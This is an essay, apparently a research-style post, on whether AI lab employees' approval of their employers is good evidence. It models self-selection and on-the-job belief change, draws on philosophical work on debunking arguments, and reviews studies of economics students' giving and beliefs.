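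*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a case that fits founders better than recruits. Several people could each start a project alone, and each would do so only if she judged it good for everyone. Their judgements contain independent random errors. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, because she can go ahead even if all the others think the project harmful. If the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. This happens even if nobody is selfish and nobody's individual judgement is biased.

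One of their historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb. These are the errors one would expect in someone who chose to take part, though one case can't show that they are typical.

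This doesn't mean that people who go ahead alone are usually wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Much progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some excess optimism helped. Either way, a lab's founder has reason to doubt her judgement if other people with the same means and the same concern for the common good decided against founding one.

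### People who have already allowed for noise

An employee could reply that she knew her estimate was noisy and corrected for it before she joined. Suppose the true values of AI companies average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in her estimates have the same standard deviation. Then her best guess is half her raw estimate, so if she rates a company at 2, she should expect its true value to be 1.

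Suppose she joins only when her raw estimate is above 1, so that her corrected estimate is above 0.5. Among the companies she would join, the true values and her corrected estimates both average 0.92. Her decision to join depended entirely on her estimate, so it gives her no new information and no reason to lower the estimate again. This reply is correct for an employee who really does reason like this, and she is not overoptimistic.

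Most people probably don't allow for the fact that overestimating an option makes them more likely to choose it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova, reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if they were unaware of this, and ended up too optimistic about what they chose. The paper's theory also predicts that people overestimate the option before they choose it, whereas theories of motivated reasoning predict that they do so afterwards. If this applies to AI labs, new recruits would already be too optimistic when they accept the offer, before pay or colleagues have influenced them.

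The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017) adds that, according to the paper, the more uncertain people are about the value of their options, the more they overestimate the one they choose. Few things seem more uncertain than the effect of an AI company on the future of humanity, so a recruit should correct her first estimate of it heavily, and she is likely to be far off if she doesn't.

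Even a careful employee can correct her estimate towards the wrong average. If she assumes that AI companies are worth 1 on average when the real figure is 0, her final estimate will be 0.5 too high, and she cannot tell this from her own calculation. In Van den Steen's paper, people start from different beliefs, so each can reason correctly from her own beliefs and still seem overoptimistic to an outsider who started from different ones.

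The reply also fails if she ignores what other people decided. Halving a positive estimate leaves it positive, so this correction alone would never stop anyone from starting a project she had judged good. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that avoiding the curse takes more. Under the same assumptions about true values and errors, a person who alone could start the project should go ahead whenever her raw estimate is above 0. If two people could start it, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, an estimate above 1. Each should ask what the project is probably worth if she is the most optimistic person in the group, because that is when her decision makes the difference. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make this calculation, because people are at best rough approximations of ideal reasoners and real values can seldom be expressed as a single number.

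One recruit rarely determines whether a company of thousands exists, so these thresholds don't apply to her directly. But the refusals of other qualified people are still evidence about the company, and she doesn't account for that evidence just by allowing for noise in her own estimate.

An employee who corrects for noise is right on average across all the companies she might have joined, but she can still be wrong about the one she did join. If its true value is 0, she and her colleagues all overrate it, because their corrected estimates are all above 0.5. If its true value is 2, their corrected estimates average 1.14, so on average they underrate it. An outsider who trusts that each of them reasoned well may therefore still be unable to tell from their opinions alone which kind of company it is.

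### Critics select themselves too

An organisation that campaigns against AI labs attracts people who think the labs do harm, so a defender of the labs can fairly ask why anyone should discount the staff's testimony but not the critics'.

The hiring model works the same way for a critical organisation as for an AI company, with believers and doubters swapped. Suppose doubters are four times as likely as believers to join the organisation. If the AI company is net positive, 72.7% of the organisation's members are doubters, and if it is not, 85.7% are. One member's criticism therefore counts only 1.18 to 1 against the company, while a member's statement that the company does more good than harm counts 1.91 to 1 in its favour. If the organisation admits only doubters, its members' unanimous condemnation provides no evidence about the company.

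The argument from noise also works in reverse. People who reject a company because their estimate of it falls below some threshold will, on average, underestimate it. Bostrom and colleagues make the equivalent point about people who can each block a project, such as committee members with a veto. They cite the Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and a single giantess refuses. A person who could block something alone should therefore be wary of acting on a slightly negative estimate.

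The symmetry objection is a good reply to anyone who discounts the staff and takes the critics at face value, but it does much less to show that the staff are reliable. If selection is equally strong on both sides, one employee's praise and one critic's condemnation are both weak evidence, and they cancel out, leaving an outsider where he started.

Selection may well be stronger on one side than the other. A fast-growing lab probably selects less strictly than a small campaign group, which may have hardly any members who like the labs. In that case, the critics' agreement should be discounted more than the staff's. But this depends on the lab and the group, so knowing that both sides select is not enough to tell whose agreement should be discounted more.

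Asking qualified people who belong to neither side would help, as long as the definition of "qualified" doesn't reintroduce the selection. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem with votes among people able to carry out a project. Those who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability, so a vote that excludes them is biased towards approval. The claim that only people who have trained frontier models understand them well enough to judge the labs has the same problem, because researchers who thought such models too dangerous to build would mostly not have learned to build them at a lab.

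### What survives selection

Staff surveys leave out how many qualified people refused offers, which is also evidence about the company. Suppose the outsider learns that ten people in the hiring model received offers and only one accepted. Each refusal counts 1.27 to 1 against the company and the acceptance counts 1.27 to 1 in favour, so the ten decisions together count about 6.9 to 1 against it. He would have this evidence without asking anyone's opinion. If he could also ask all ten what they thought, he would recover all the information lost through selection.

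Real refusals are harder to interpret because people also turn down jobs over the salary, the city or a better offer. The model allows for this by having 20% of believers refuse, but an outsider who doesn't know the corresponding figure for a real lab can't tell how much evidence a refusal provides. Offers must also go to a cross-section of qualified people for the refusal rate to be informative. If most doubters never apply, a lab could have nearly all its offers accepted even though most qualified people would refuse to work there. The outsider would need to count those who never applied, which is much harder than counting rejected offers.

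*Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) models investors with different private information and finds that selection bias can make them overoptimistic, so that they invest too much. The presence of rational investors makes the others even more overoptimistic. If the parallel holds, an applicant who asks only people who joined a lab whether it does good can make the same mistake, and should also speak to a few people who declined to work there.

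Selection reduces the value of employees' opinions more than the value of their arguments. If an employee argues that her lab's published safety research has made rival models safer, a listener can read the research and check whether the rivals used it, so the argument is as good as it would be from a stranger. But selection does affect which arguments he hears, because people who joined for certain reasons will mostly give him those reasons. He can partly correct for this by asking her for the best objection she knows and how she answered it. If she took the objection seriously and might have changed her mind, she meets Goldman's condition for adding something to what her colleagues have already told him.

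This requires a listener who can follow the argument. Goldman points out that novices usually lack some of the expert's premises and know few of the possible objections. He suggests that they look at track records. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, if a safety researcher predicts before a model's release which of its safeguards users will break, outsiders can check the prediction a few months later. A good record on such questions is a reason to take her more seriously on related questions, even if her employer hired only people who approve of it. It helps less with her judgement that the company is net positive, because nobody can observe what the world would have been like without the company.

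## What belief change does to the value of staff testimony

People who say that lab employees approve of their employer only because it pays them are making what philosophers call a debunking argument. It attacks a belief by explaining where the belief came from, without showing that it is false. Spelled out for an AI lab, it has two premises and two conclusions:

- The job caused the employee to believe that the company is net positive.
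- The job would have caused this belief whether or not it was true.
- Therefore her belief is no evidence to anyone who hears about it.
- Therefore she should hold it less firmly herself.

Philosophers have mostly discussed what the believer should do, but a legislator or journalist cares more about what a listener can learn from the employee's testimony. These questions may have different answers, because an employee can be entitled to keep a belief even if it gives an outsider no evidence about the employer.

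### What it means to believe something because of a job

In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen (2000) describes choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate work in philosophy in 1961. He went to Oxford, where philosophers liked to sort truths into analytic ones, which are true just because of what the words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, denied that there were any analytic truths. In his second year Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were not good. But most people of his generation who studied at Harvard rejected the distinction. He couldn't believe this was an accident, and concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction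 is sound.

Cohen meant that education explained why he believed one thing and his Harvard contemporaries the opposite, when neither side had better evidence or had thought about it more carefully. He could still have had reasons for his belief and have examined it. So when an engineer says that the arguments convinced her, that doesn't rule out the influence of her job. She may have heard those arguments at work, from people she liked, and she might have heard the opposite ones just as often if she had worked somewhere else.

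Cohen's own case is an unusually clear example of belief change. He had no view on whether Quine was better than Oxford's best-known philosopher, and chose Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. But one of his teachers in Montreal recommended Harvard because of Quine, and students who took such advice may already have been inclined to agree with Quine, so selection could explain some of the contrast between the universities. Many lab employees probably resemble those students more than they resemble Cohen. If an engineer already thought well of Anthropic when she applied, the job did not cause her belief. The debunking argument then doesn't apply to how she formed the belief, though it might apply to why she still holds it.

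Showing that a job caused a belief does not by itself discredit the belief. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which is caused by his memory that the baby's name is Owen. That memory is also a good reason for the belief. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as one that affected a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true, and she deliberately leaves open whether such an influence does any harm. An engineer's job could cause her to believe that her company does good through her salary, which is irrelevant in this sense, or through the test results she reads at work, which may not be.

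### Whether the job would have convinced them anyway

The value of staff testimony depends almost entirely on whether the job would have caused the belief even if it were false. In the hiring model's invented figures, 60% of qualified people think a company is net positive when it is, and 40% think so when it isn't. Suppose the company now hires a cross-section of these people, so there is no selection, and some of the doubters later come to think it is net positive.

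| What happens to the doubters | Staff who agree if the company is net positive | Staff who agree if it is not | One assent | One dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None convert | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 in favour | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Half convert either way | 80% | 70% | 1.14 to 1 in favour | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Half convert if it is net positive, a fifth if it is not | 80% | 52% | 1.54 to 1 in favour | 2.4 to 1 against |

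At a company that does good, four in five employees agree in both of the lower rows, and the job has changed as many minds in one row as in the other. But an outsider who starts at 50% and hears one employee agree should move to 53% if the change was truth-blind and to 61% if it was truth-tracking. If he hears one disagree, he should drop to 40% if the change was truth-blind and to 29% if it was truth-tracking.

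Truth-blind belief change converts the same fraction of doubters at good and bad companies, so an employee's dissent is as informative as it was before. Selection, by contrast, makes dissent more informative, and outsiders can still question the people who turned the job down. When a doubter converts, her old opinion is lost unless she wrote it down or told someone.

The debunker's conclusion for listeners is a little too strong. After truth-blind belief change, an employee's assent still has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, because an employee picked at random may have believed all along. The ratio falls to exactly 1 only if every doubter converts.

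Now suppose the outsider knows that a particular engineer joined as a doubter and later changed her mind. Her original doubt counted 1.5 to 1 against the company. If half of doubters convert whether or not the company is net positive, her conversion adds no evidence, and her story still counts 1.5 to 1 against the company. If half convert when the company is net positive but only a fifth do when it isn't, her conversion counts 2.5 to 1 in its favour. Combined with her original doubt, that gives 1.67 to 1 in favour, which is stronger evidence than the 1.5 to 1 from someone who believed from the start. The value of a convert's testimony therefore depends on how much more often doubters convert when the company is net positive.

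"I was sceptical until I worked there" is hard to interpret, because an employee who says it may have learned something about the lab, but would say the same if their opinion had improved for reasons unrelated to whether the lab deserved it.

An anonymous assent loses value if staff learn only a modest amount on the job. A bad company has more doubters to convert (60% of the staff, compared with 40% at a good one), so equal conversion rates produce more converts there. For an assent to stay at 1.5, doubters must be 2.25 times as likely to convert at a good company as at a bad one. If 50% convert at a good company and 30% at a bad one, the job does teach people something, but an assent is worth only 1.38. An outsider who could identify the converts would lose nothing, since each conversion would count 1.67 in the company's favour, but in most surveys he can't.

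Belief change could also be more common at harmful companies, since a company with a bad reputation might have to pay more and work harder to reassure its recruits. If half the doubters converted at harmful companies and only a fifth at good ones, 70% of staff would think well of their employer at the harmful ones and 68% at the good ones. An employee's praise would then be very slight evidence against her employer.

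Agreement among a majority of the staff is as hard to interpret here as it was under selection of unknown strength. If half the doubters convert, 80% agreement points to a net-positive company. But if two-thirds convert, a company that is not net positive also reaches 80%.

Pay and the wish to fit in seem to change employees' beliefs regardless of what is true. Facts and arguments seem more likely to lead to true beliefs, but a fact can be evidence on one question and not on another. Suppose a safety researcher comes to think her company is net positive after seeing good test results. She probably wouldn't have seen them at a careless company, so they are evidence about its safeguards. But she would have seen the same results at a careful company that does harm by making its rivals hurry, so they don't help her tell whether her company does that harm. A large part of the case against the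 labs is about their effect on everyone else, while employees' inside knowledge is mostly about what happens within the company.

### Why an employee can't settle it by checking her reasons

Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data convincing and buy your grandmother a dog. Then the experimenters write to say that the video shown to half the participants contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They can't tell you which half you were in.

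You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky enough to get the harmless video, because this assumes the claim in doubt. Vavova's principle is that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Independent" means setting aside both the belief and the arguments that led you to it. An employee who wonders whether her job would have convinced her of a falsehood can't settle the question by reviewing the case for the company and finding it still persuasive, because she would find it persuasive even if it were wrong.

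The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. As Vavova reports his view, someone with good reasons for a belief can consider himself lucky that his upbringing inclined him towards it. She replies that this would let people ignore even the discovery that someone had hypnotised them into a belief about the capital of Maine, which seems a decisive objection.

But her principle also protects employees from unsupported accusations. The experimenter in the story knows that somebody *could* have shown her subliminal cues too, but she can disregard this because she has no reason to think anyone did, whereas the participant has been told that the chance is one in two. Likewise, a critic who tells an engineer "you would say that, they pay you" has only pointed to a possibility. The engineer needs to revise her belief if she has evidence that jobs like hers often change people's minds regardless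 of the truth, and how much she should revise it depends on how often this happens.

The conversion model gives a rough idea of how much she should adjust her belief. Suppose that before joining she gave the company a 30% chance of being net positive, and she now believes that it is. If her change of mind was truth-blind, then setting aside the arguments, she should return to 30%. If it was truth-tracking at the rates above, her conversion should raise her estimate to 52%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her estimate should be 38%. None of these figures would justify much confidence that the company is net positive.

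Vavova thinks Cohen, too, plausibly had good reason to worry, if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. Cohen considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, but their students came away with opposite views. At least one of the two was therefore misleading its students, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard.

Suppose an engineer has equally attractive offers from OpenAI and Anthropic and chooses one because of the city. Working there could then lead her to believe it is the better company. If staff at each company think theirs is the better of the two, some of them are wrong, and she would probably hold the opposite view if she had preferred the other city. This comparison casts less doubt on her belief that her company is net positive, since both companies could be. To test that belief in the same way, she would have to imagine having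 joined an organisation that campaigns against the labs, and ask whether she would now condemn them with equal conviction. Campaigners should likewise ask whether they would now be defending the labs if they had joined one.

She might reply that she has heard a much better case for the company from the inside than its critics ever hear. Cohen considered this kind of reply, which he called the depth solution. On this view, communists and Catholics each know a more sophisticated case for their own beliefs than their opponents do. He thought this explained how intelligent people come to disagree, but gave none of them a reason to keep their beliefs, because each can assume that the other side has an equally deep case.

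Cohen allowed that some differences in upbringing are harmless. A person whose parents taught her that the earth is round can admit that other parents might have taught her it was flat, because she can show that her grounds are better. Lab employees may sometimes be in her position, since they have some grounds that outsiders lack, such as results from unreleased models. But they are not in her position when the critic is a former colleague like Jacob Coxon, who had also seen Anthropic from the inside.

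White thinks that this kind of disagreement is the whole problem. According to Vavova, he imagines a case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen can be sure that any it admitted would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but because intelligent people would disagree with him. On that view, an employee should be troubled by Coxon's disagreement but needn't worry separately about her own shares. Vavova answers that people brainwashed by a dictator would have reason to distrust their beliefs even if nobody disagreed. The conversion model supports Vavova, at least for listeners. If a job converted every doubter regardless of the truth, the staff would all agree, but their opinions would be worthless as evidence.

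### Whether the employee should believe it less

Cohen set out his worry as a formal argument. The first premise is that it isn't rational to believe one thing rather than another when you know you lack good reason to. The second is that you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the opposite. The third is that many people can see, on reflection, that they hold their religious or political beliefs because of their upbringing and not because they have better grounds. The conclusion is that those beliefs are irrational. Cohen found it hard to fault the premises or accept the conclusion, and he never decided whether the argument was sound.

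The political theorist Brian Barry objected that this would make ordinary disagreements irrational. Two friends might agree about a play's strengths and weaknesses but differ over how good it was, and surely both can keep their opinions. Cohen replied that it depends on how they explain the difference. They can comfortably keep disagreeing if each thinks he is the better judge of plays, but it becomes odd for either to persist if they attribute the difference to their backgrounds.

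*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) offers believers a better defence. It argues for permissivism, the view that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational conclusion. Palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs have read the same papers, and it seems wrong to call all but one group of them irrational. They may have different standards of reasoning, meaning that they weigh kinds of evidence differently.

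To show when a belief's origin matters, Schoenfield describes a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a drug in her coffee that nearly always makes people get logic problems wrong. The student should clearly become less confident, and Schoenfield considers two explanations: her belief may well be irrational, or it may well be false. With a logic problem, a belief that is likely to be irrational is also likely to be false, but when the evidence permits two answers, a belief can be rational and still have a good chance of being false. Someone from a religious community might learn that if she had grown up elsewhere, she would have rejected the arguments for God that she now accepts and become an atheist. If both conclusions are rational, she would have ended up with a rational belief in either place, though not necessarily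 a true one.

Schoenfield argues that only the risk of irrationality should make a person retreat from a belief. If the risk of falsehood were enough, people would have to give up their beliefs whenever the evidence permits two answers, even without any suspicious influence, and then the evidence would not really permit two answers. She concludes that when the evidence does permit two answers, people need not become significantly less confident on learning where their beliefs came from.

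Whether an AI company is net positive is plausibly a permissive case, since two people can read the same documents and weigh a faster AI race against better safety research differently without either making a mistake. If an engineer learned one of the reasonable weightings from her colleagues, Schoenfield's argument implies that she can keep the resulting belief.

Permissivism does not protect an engineer if her job made her break her own standards. Vavova raises this objection to permissivism in general, and notes that Schoenfield herself thinks Cohen may have reasoned in a way that conflicted with his other beliefs and standards. An engineer has the same problem if she demands careful measurements for any claim about a model but accepts a rough story about why the world needs her employer. This kind of double standard is fairly easy to look for, unlike many influences on belief.

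Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the appeal to standards does not remove the arbitrariness. At a lab, for example, the engineer may have acquired her standards from the same colleagues who gave her the belief. Schoenfield concedes that people cannot justify their basic standards without relying on them, but she thinks this is also true of people who reject permissivism.

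She discusses a pill that would change a person's standards of reasoning. Someone who took it would be reasoning properly by their new standards, but they should refuse it beforehand because, by their present standards, the new ones are less likely to lead them to the truth. Her argument implies that an applicant who expects a job to change how she weighs evidence, rather than just give her more of it, should view the job the same way. She can foresee that she will justifiably approve of the company in two years without treating that as a reason to approve of it now.

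Other philosophers have looked for intermediate answers. In *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, Silva (2018) argues that learning where a belief came from can, by itself, affect how well justified it is. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning this is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, and argues that it can still be a reason to inquire further. Most lab employees are probably in a gray case, since they have some reason to suspect that their job affected their opinion but no good way to measure how much.

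None of these responses helps a listener. If half the doubters come to think well of the company whether or not it deserves it, a conversion is no evidence about the company, even if every convert reasoned impeccably. Schoenfield distinguishes the risk of irrationality from the risk of falsehood, and the listener still faces the second when the employee has avoided the first.

### "I believed it before I was paid"

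If an employee already thought well of the company when she applied, she can reasonably deny that its money caused her belief. Joe Carlsmith, for example, published his reasons for thinking Anthropic net positive as he was leaving his previous employer. But her job may still affect whether she keeps the belief. She may have been right when she joined, and much may have happened since that would have changed her mind if she had worked elsewhere.

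Suppose that, without the job, 10% of people who believe the company is net positive would give up that belief over the next few years if it were true, and 50% would if it were false. Continued belief would then be further evidence that the company is net positive, because it would be 1.8 times as likely if the belief were true (90%) as if it were false (50%). If the job prevented half of those changes of mind, the ratio would fall to 1.27 (95% to 75%). If it prevented all of them, the ratio would be 1, and continued belief would add no evidence.

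This multiplies the weight of her original opinion. If she believed at the start and still believes, and nothing stopped her from changing her mind, her opinion counts 1.5 × 1.8, or 2.7 to 1, in the company's favour. If the job stopped her from changing her mind, it counts only the original 1.5 to 1. She is then like someone who recommends a restaurant where she last ate three years ago. Her recommendation was sound when she formed it and is still some evidence, but repeating it every year adds nothing.

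Some employees would have stopped believing in the company if the job hadn't kept them from doing so, and their testimony would have been valuable. If believers give up a true belief 10% of the time and a false one 50% of the time, each loss of belief is 5 to 1 evidence against the company. Taken together with the person's original belief, it is 3.3 to 1 evidence against. When a company prevents these changes of mind, nobody hears this testimony or can tell that it is missing.

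An employee can't easily notice that her job has kept her opinion of the company from changing. Someone whose opinion has changed can remember thinking differently and ask why, but an employee who has thought the same for three years has no change to examine, and may take the steadiness as a sign of independence. She would do better to ask what she has learned since joining that ought to have lowered her opinion, and whether it did. If her opinion has never fallen through several years of mixed news, that should worry her a bit. A campaigner who condemned the labs before anyone paid her to can also say that her opinion came before the pay, but that defence is just as incomplete, and she should ask what has raised her opinion of them.

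### The effects compared

The table below shows each process acting alone, at the rates used so far. The column on majorities shows the effect of knowing only that more than half the staff agree, at a company with thousands of employees who form their opinions separately. For prevented change, the comparison is with staff who are free to give up their beliefs. Of these, 54% would agree if the company is net positive and 20% if it is not.

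At a real company, selection and belief change act together, and their effects don't simply multiply. If believers are four times as likely to join, and half the remaining doubters then convert whether or not the company is good, agreement is 93% at a good company and 86% at a bad one. One employee's agreement then favors the company being good by 1.08 to 1, while one employee's dissent favors it being bad by 1.91 to 1. Selection makes dissent more informative, and these conversions don't change how informative it is.

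| Process | Staff who agree: net positive / not | One assent | A majority | One dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 40% | 1.5 in favour | Strong evidence in favour | 1.5 against |
| Selection | 86% / 73% | Falls to 1.18 | No evidence, since most agree either way | Rises to 1.91 against |
| Truth-blind change | 80% / 70% | Falls to 1.14 | No evidence, since most agree either way | Stays at 1.5 against |
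| Truth-tracking change | 80% / 52% | Rises to 1.54 | Almost no evidence by itself, but its size is very informative | Rises to 2.4 against |
| Prevented change | 60% / 40%, instead of 54% / 20% | 1.5, instead of 2.7 | Still strong evidence, but the gap is 20 points instead of 34 | 1.5 against, instead of 1.74 |

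## Studies of other occupations that separated selection from belief change

To tell selection from belief change, a researcher would ideally ask people what they think before they take a job and again a few years later, and do the same with similar people who went elsewhere. None of the studies below did all of this for people's opinions of their employer's effect on the world. Studies of students have the best designs, because universities can observe them before their first lecture. Studies of Google employees and mortgage bankers have weaker designs, but they measured beliefs closer to the one at issue.

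### Donations by economics students

Textbook economics mostly assumes that people pursue their own interest, and critics have long suspected that studying it makes students selfish. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) collected evidence in *Does studying economics inhibit cooperation?* that economists behave more selfishly than other people. They acknowledged that this could be because selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. They also asked students the same questions about honesty at the start and end of a term, and concluded that economics students had become less honest. That conclusion is hard to rely on because, as Dzionek-Kozłowska, Malaczewska and colleagues point out in *Side Effects May Include Selfishness?* (2025), Frank and his colleagues gave no group sizes or significance tests, so nobody can tell whether the change was more than chance. They add that a 1996 replication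 that fixed some of these faults found no significant differences.

Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, had much better data. Every semester, the University of Zurich's registration form asked each student whether to give 7 Swiss francs (about $4) to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The university's accounts provided panel data (records that follow the same people over time) covering 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters.

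Overall, 61.8% of economics students gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of other students. The gap varied widely by stage of study. Students enter the main stage after about two years if they pass their exams.

| Stage | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semester | 68.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 points |
| Basic stage, including first semester | 67.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 points |
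| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 13.9 points |
| Doctoral study | 61.3% | 60.6% | −0.7 points |

Economics students were already less likely to give than other students when they made their first decision, before attending any lectures, so university teaching can't have caused that difference. Their earlier schooling might have, since students from schools with an economic orientation gave less often, but the results are the same when Frey and Meier leave them out.

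Two years of studying economics probably didn't cause most of the jump to almost 14 points in the main stage. Many students fail the exams, so the people in the main stage are a different group from those who started. Economics students also split at this point into business students and what Zurich calls political economists, who study economic theory most intensively. While they were all still taking the same basic courses, 61% of the future business students gave, compared with 73% of the future political economists. If theory made people selfish, the political economists should have been the least likely to give, but in the main stage 66% of them gave, compared with 54% of business students.

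To remove the effect of who had left, Frey and Meier compared each student with the same student at other times. This method, known as fixed effects, controls for everything about a person that doesn't change, such as their upbringing. It can use only people whose decision changed at least once, which left 7,129 students. Among them, entering the main stage did not make economics students less likely to give relative to other students, and neither did extra semesters of economics. So most of the apparent change in conduct came from changes in the mix of students.

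This null result is less precise than the huge sample suggests. The published estimate and its margin of error imply that, relative to other students, entering the main stage could have lowered an economics student's chance of giving from 50% to about 42% or raised it to about 64%. An 8-point fall would be larger than the whole gap between economics students and the rest, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect.

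Refusing to give also doesn't necessarily show selfishness, because a student may simply have a low opinion of the fund. In Frey and Meier's anonymous survey, which 2,321 students answered in full, economics students thought less of the two funds and were further to the right politically. Among students with similar incomes, politics and views of the funds, economics students were about 11 points *more* likely to say that they gave. This complicates research on selfishness, but it makes the study more relevant to the question about lab employees, which is also about people's opinion of an organisation.

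The result also depends on the comparison group, the people a researcher uses to estimate what would have happened anyway. Before the correction for individual differences, entering the main stage appeared to make business students 7.5 points less likely to give, relative to arts students. But it appeared to make veterinary students 8 points less likely, and there is little reason to think veterinary courses teach self-interest. A researcher who compared business students only with arts students would have attributed the difference to the business courses.

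### Who changes when they study economics

In a similar study, *Selection or indoctrination* (2011), the economists Bauman and Rose tracked 8,743 University of Washington students from 1999 to 2002. When students registered for classes online, the university asked whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. According to Bauman's *The Dismal Education* (2011), about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a typical quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

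Taking economics classes had no significant effect on how much economics majors gave later, but it reduced later giving among students who majored in something else. Bauman suggests that these students suffered a "loss of innocence", whereas the majors had either lost theirs in high school or never had any.

A critic quoted by Econlib (2011) objected that students who have studied the merits of capitalism will be less willing to fund its detractors, for reasons unrelated to greed. Bauman replied that economics students in Zurich also gave less, even though the money went to needy and foreign students. The objection still seems fair for WashPIRG. If it is right, the courses changed what some students thought of an organisation, which is more relevant to lab employees than a change in the students' generosity would be.

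The difference between majors and other students may carry over to AI labs too. People who chose to major in economics already had an economist's outlook, so the classes had little effect on them and more on students who took only a course or two. A safety researcher who spent months deciding whether to join a lab may resemble the majors, while a lawyer or accountant who took a well-paid job without thinking much about AI may resemble the other students. The OpenAI commenter quoted earlier thought that most of the company's staff had no strong beliefs about where their work was heading. If so, selection could explain the agreement among the most committed staff, while belief change could explain more of it among everyone else.

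More recent studies have surveyed students directly. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change rather than where they end up. Suppose support for free markets rises by 5 points among economics students during a semester, and by 4 points among students of another subject. The estimated effect of studying economics is then 1 point, even if the economics students favored markets much more to begin with. This estimate assumes that, without the course, the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

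*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) compared students in four microeconomics courses with students in a nutrition class at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Of the 295 students enrolled, 207 answered a survey at both the beginning and end of the semester. The survey included policy questions and games with real money, in which a selfish player would keep more. At the start, the economics students had a far better opinion of markets than the nutrition students, and were slightly more right-wing and slightly less generous. The two groups changed by similar amounts over the semester.

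The one possible exception was that, by the end, economics students were less opposed to a statement that immigration should be prohibited unless the immigrants would improve current residents' quality of life. Slides on an earlier version, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), report a change of 0.33 standard deviations (standard error 0.13). This was only borderline significant after a correction for the number of questions asked, and most economics students still disagreed with the statement. With that standard error, the study would often have missed an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation on this question. The comparison group was also small, as only 46 of the 202 students in that version were not taking microeconomics.

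Two panel studies from 2025 had conflicting results. Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2025), in *Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?*, followed business and law students through a standard microeconomics course. They attributed the differences they found in behaviour mainly to self-selection, and found no evidence that the course changed anyone. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 students in three cohorts of a business and economics degree. The students' prosocial values, which favour helping others, declined over time relative to those of a comparison group of similar students. Younger students changed more, and the results differed between specialisms such as accounting and finance.

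The length of exposure could explain the disagreement if years among like-minded classmates change students more than a single course does, but Frey and Meier observed some students for five semesters and still found no change. Differences in what the studies measured may matter more, since a student's stated values can shift without affecting whether she ticks a box to give away a few francs. However, Sundemo and Löfgren's 2022 working paper, *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, reports that stated values and generous behaviour were strongly correlated.

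### Beliefs about how the world works

A belief about the world, such as "my company is net positive", may be easier to change than a disposition like generosity. Goossens and Méon asked a large group of first-year and final-year students whether voluntary transactions benefit both sides, a central claim of economics. Economics and business students were already more likely than other students to agree in their first year, and the gap was wider in the final year. Students of the same subject also held more similar beliefs in the final year. Goossens and Méon conclude that both selection and learning contributed.

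The gap widened because economics students agreed more by the final year and other students agreed less, so we can't attribute the whole increase to economics teaching. Similarly, the gap between AI lab staff and the public could widen just because the public turned against the labs, though the staff's jobs might have kept them from doing the same.

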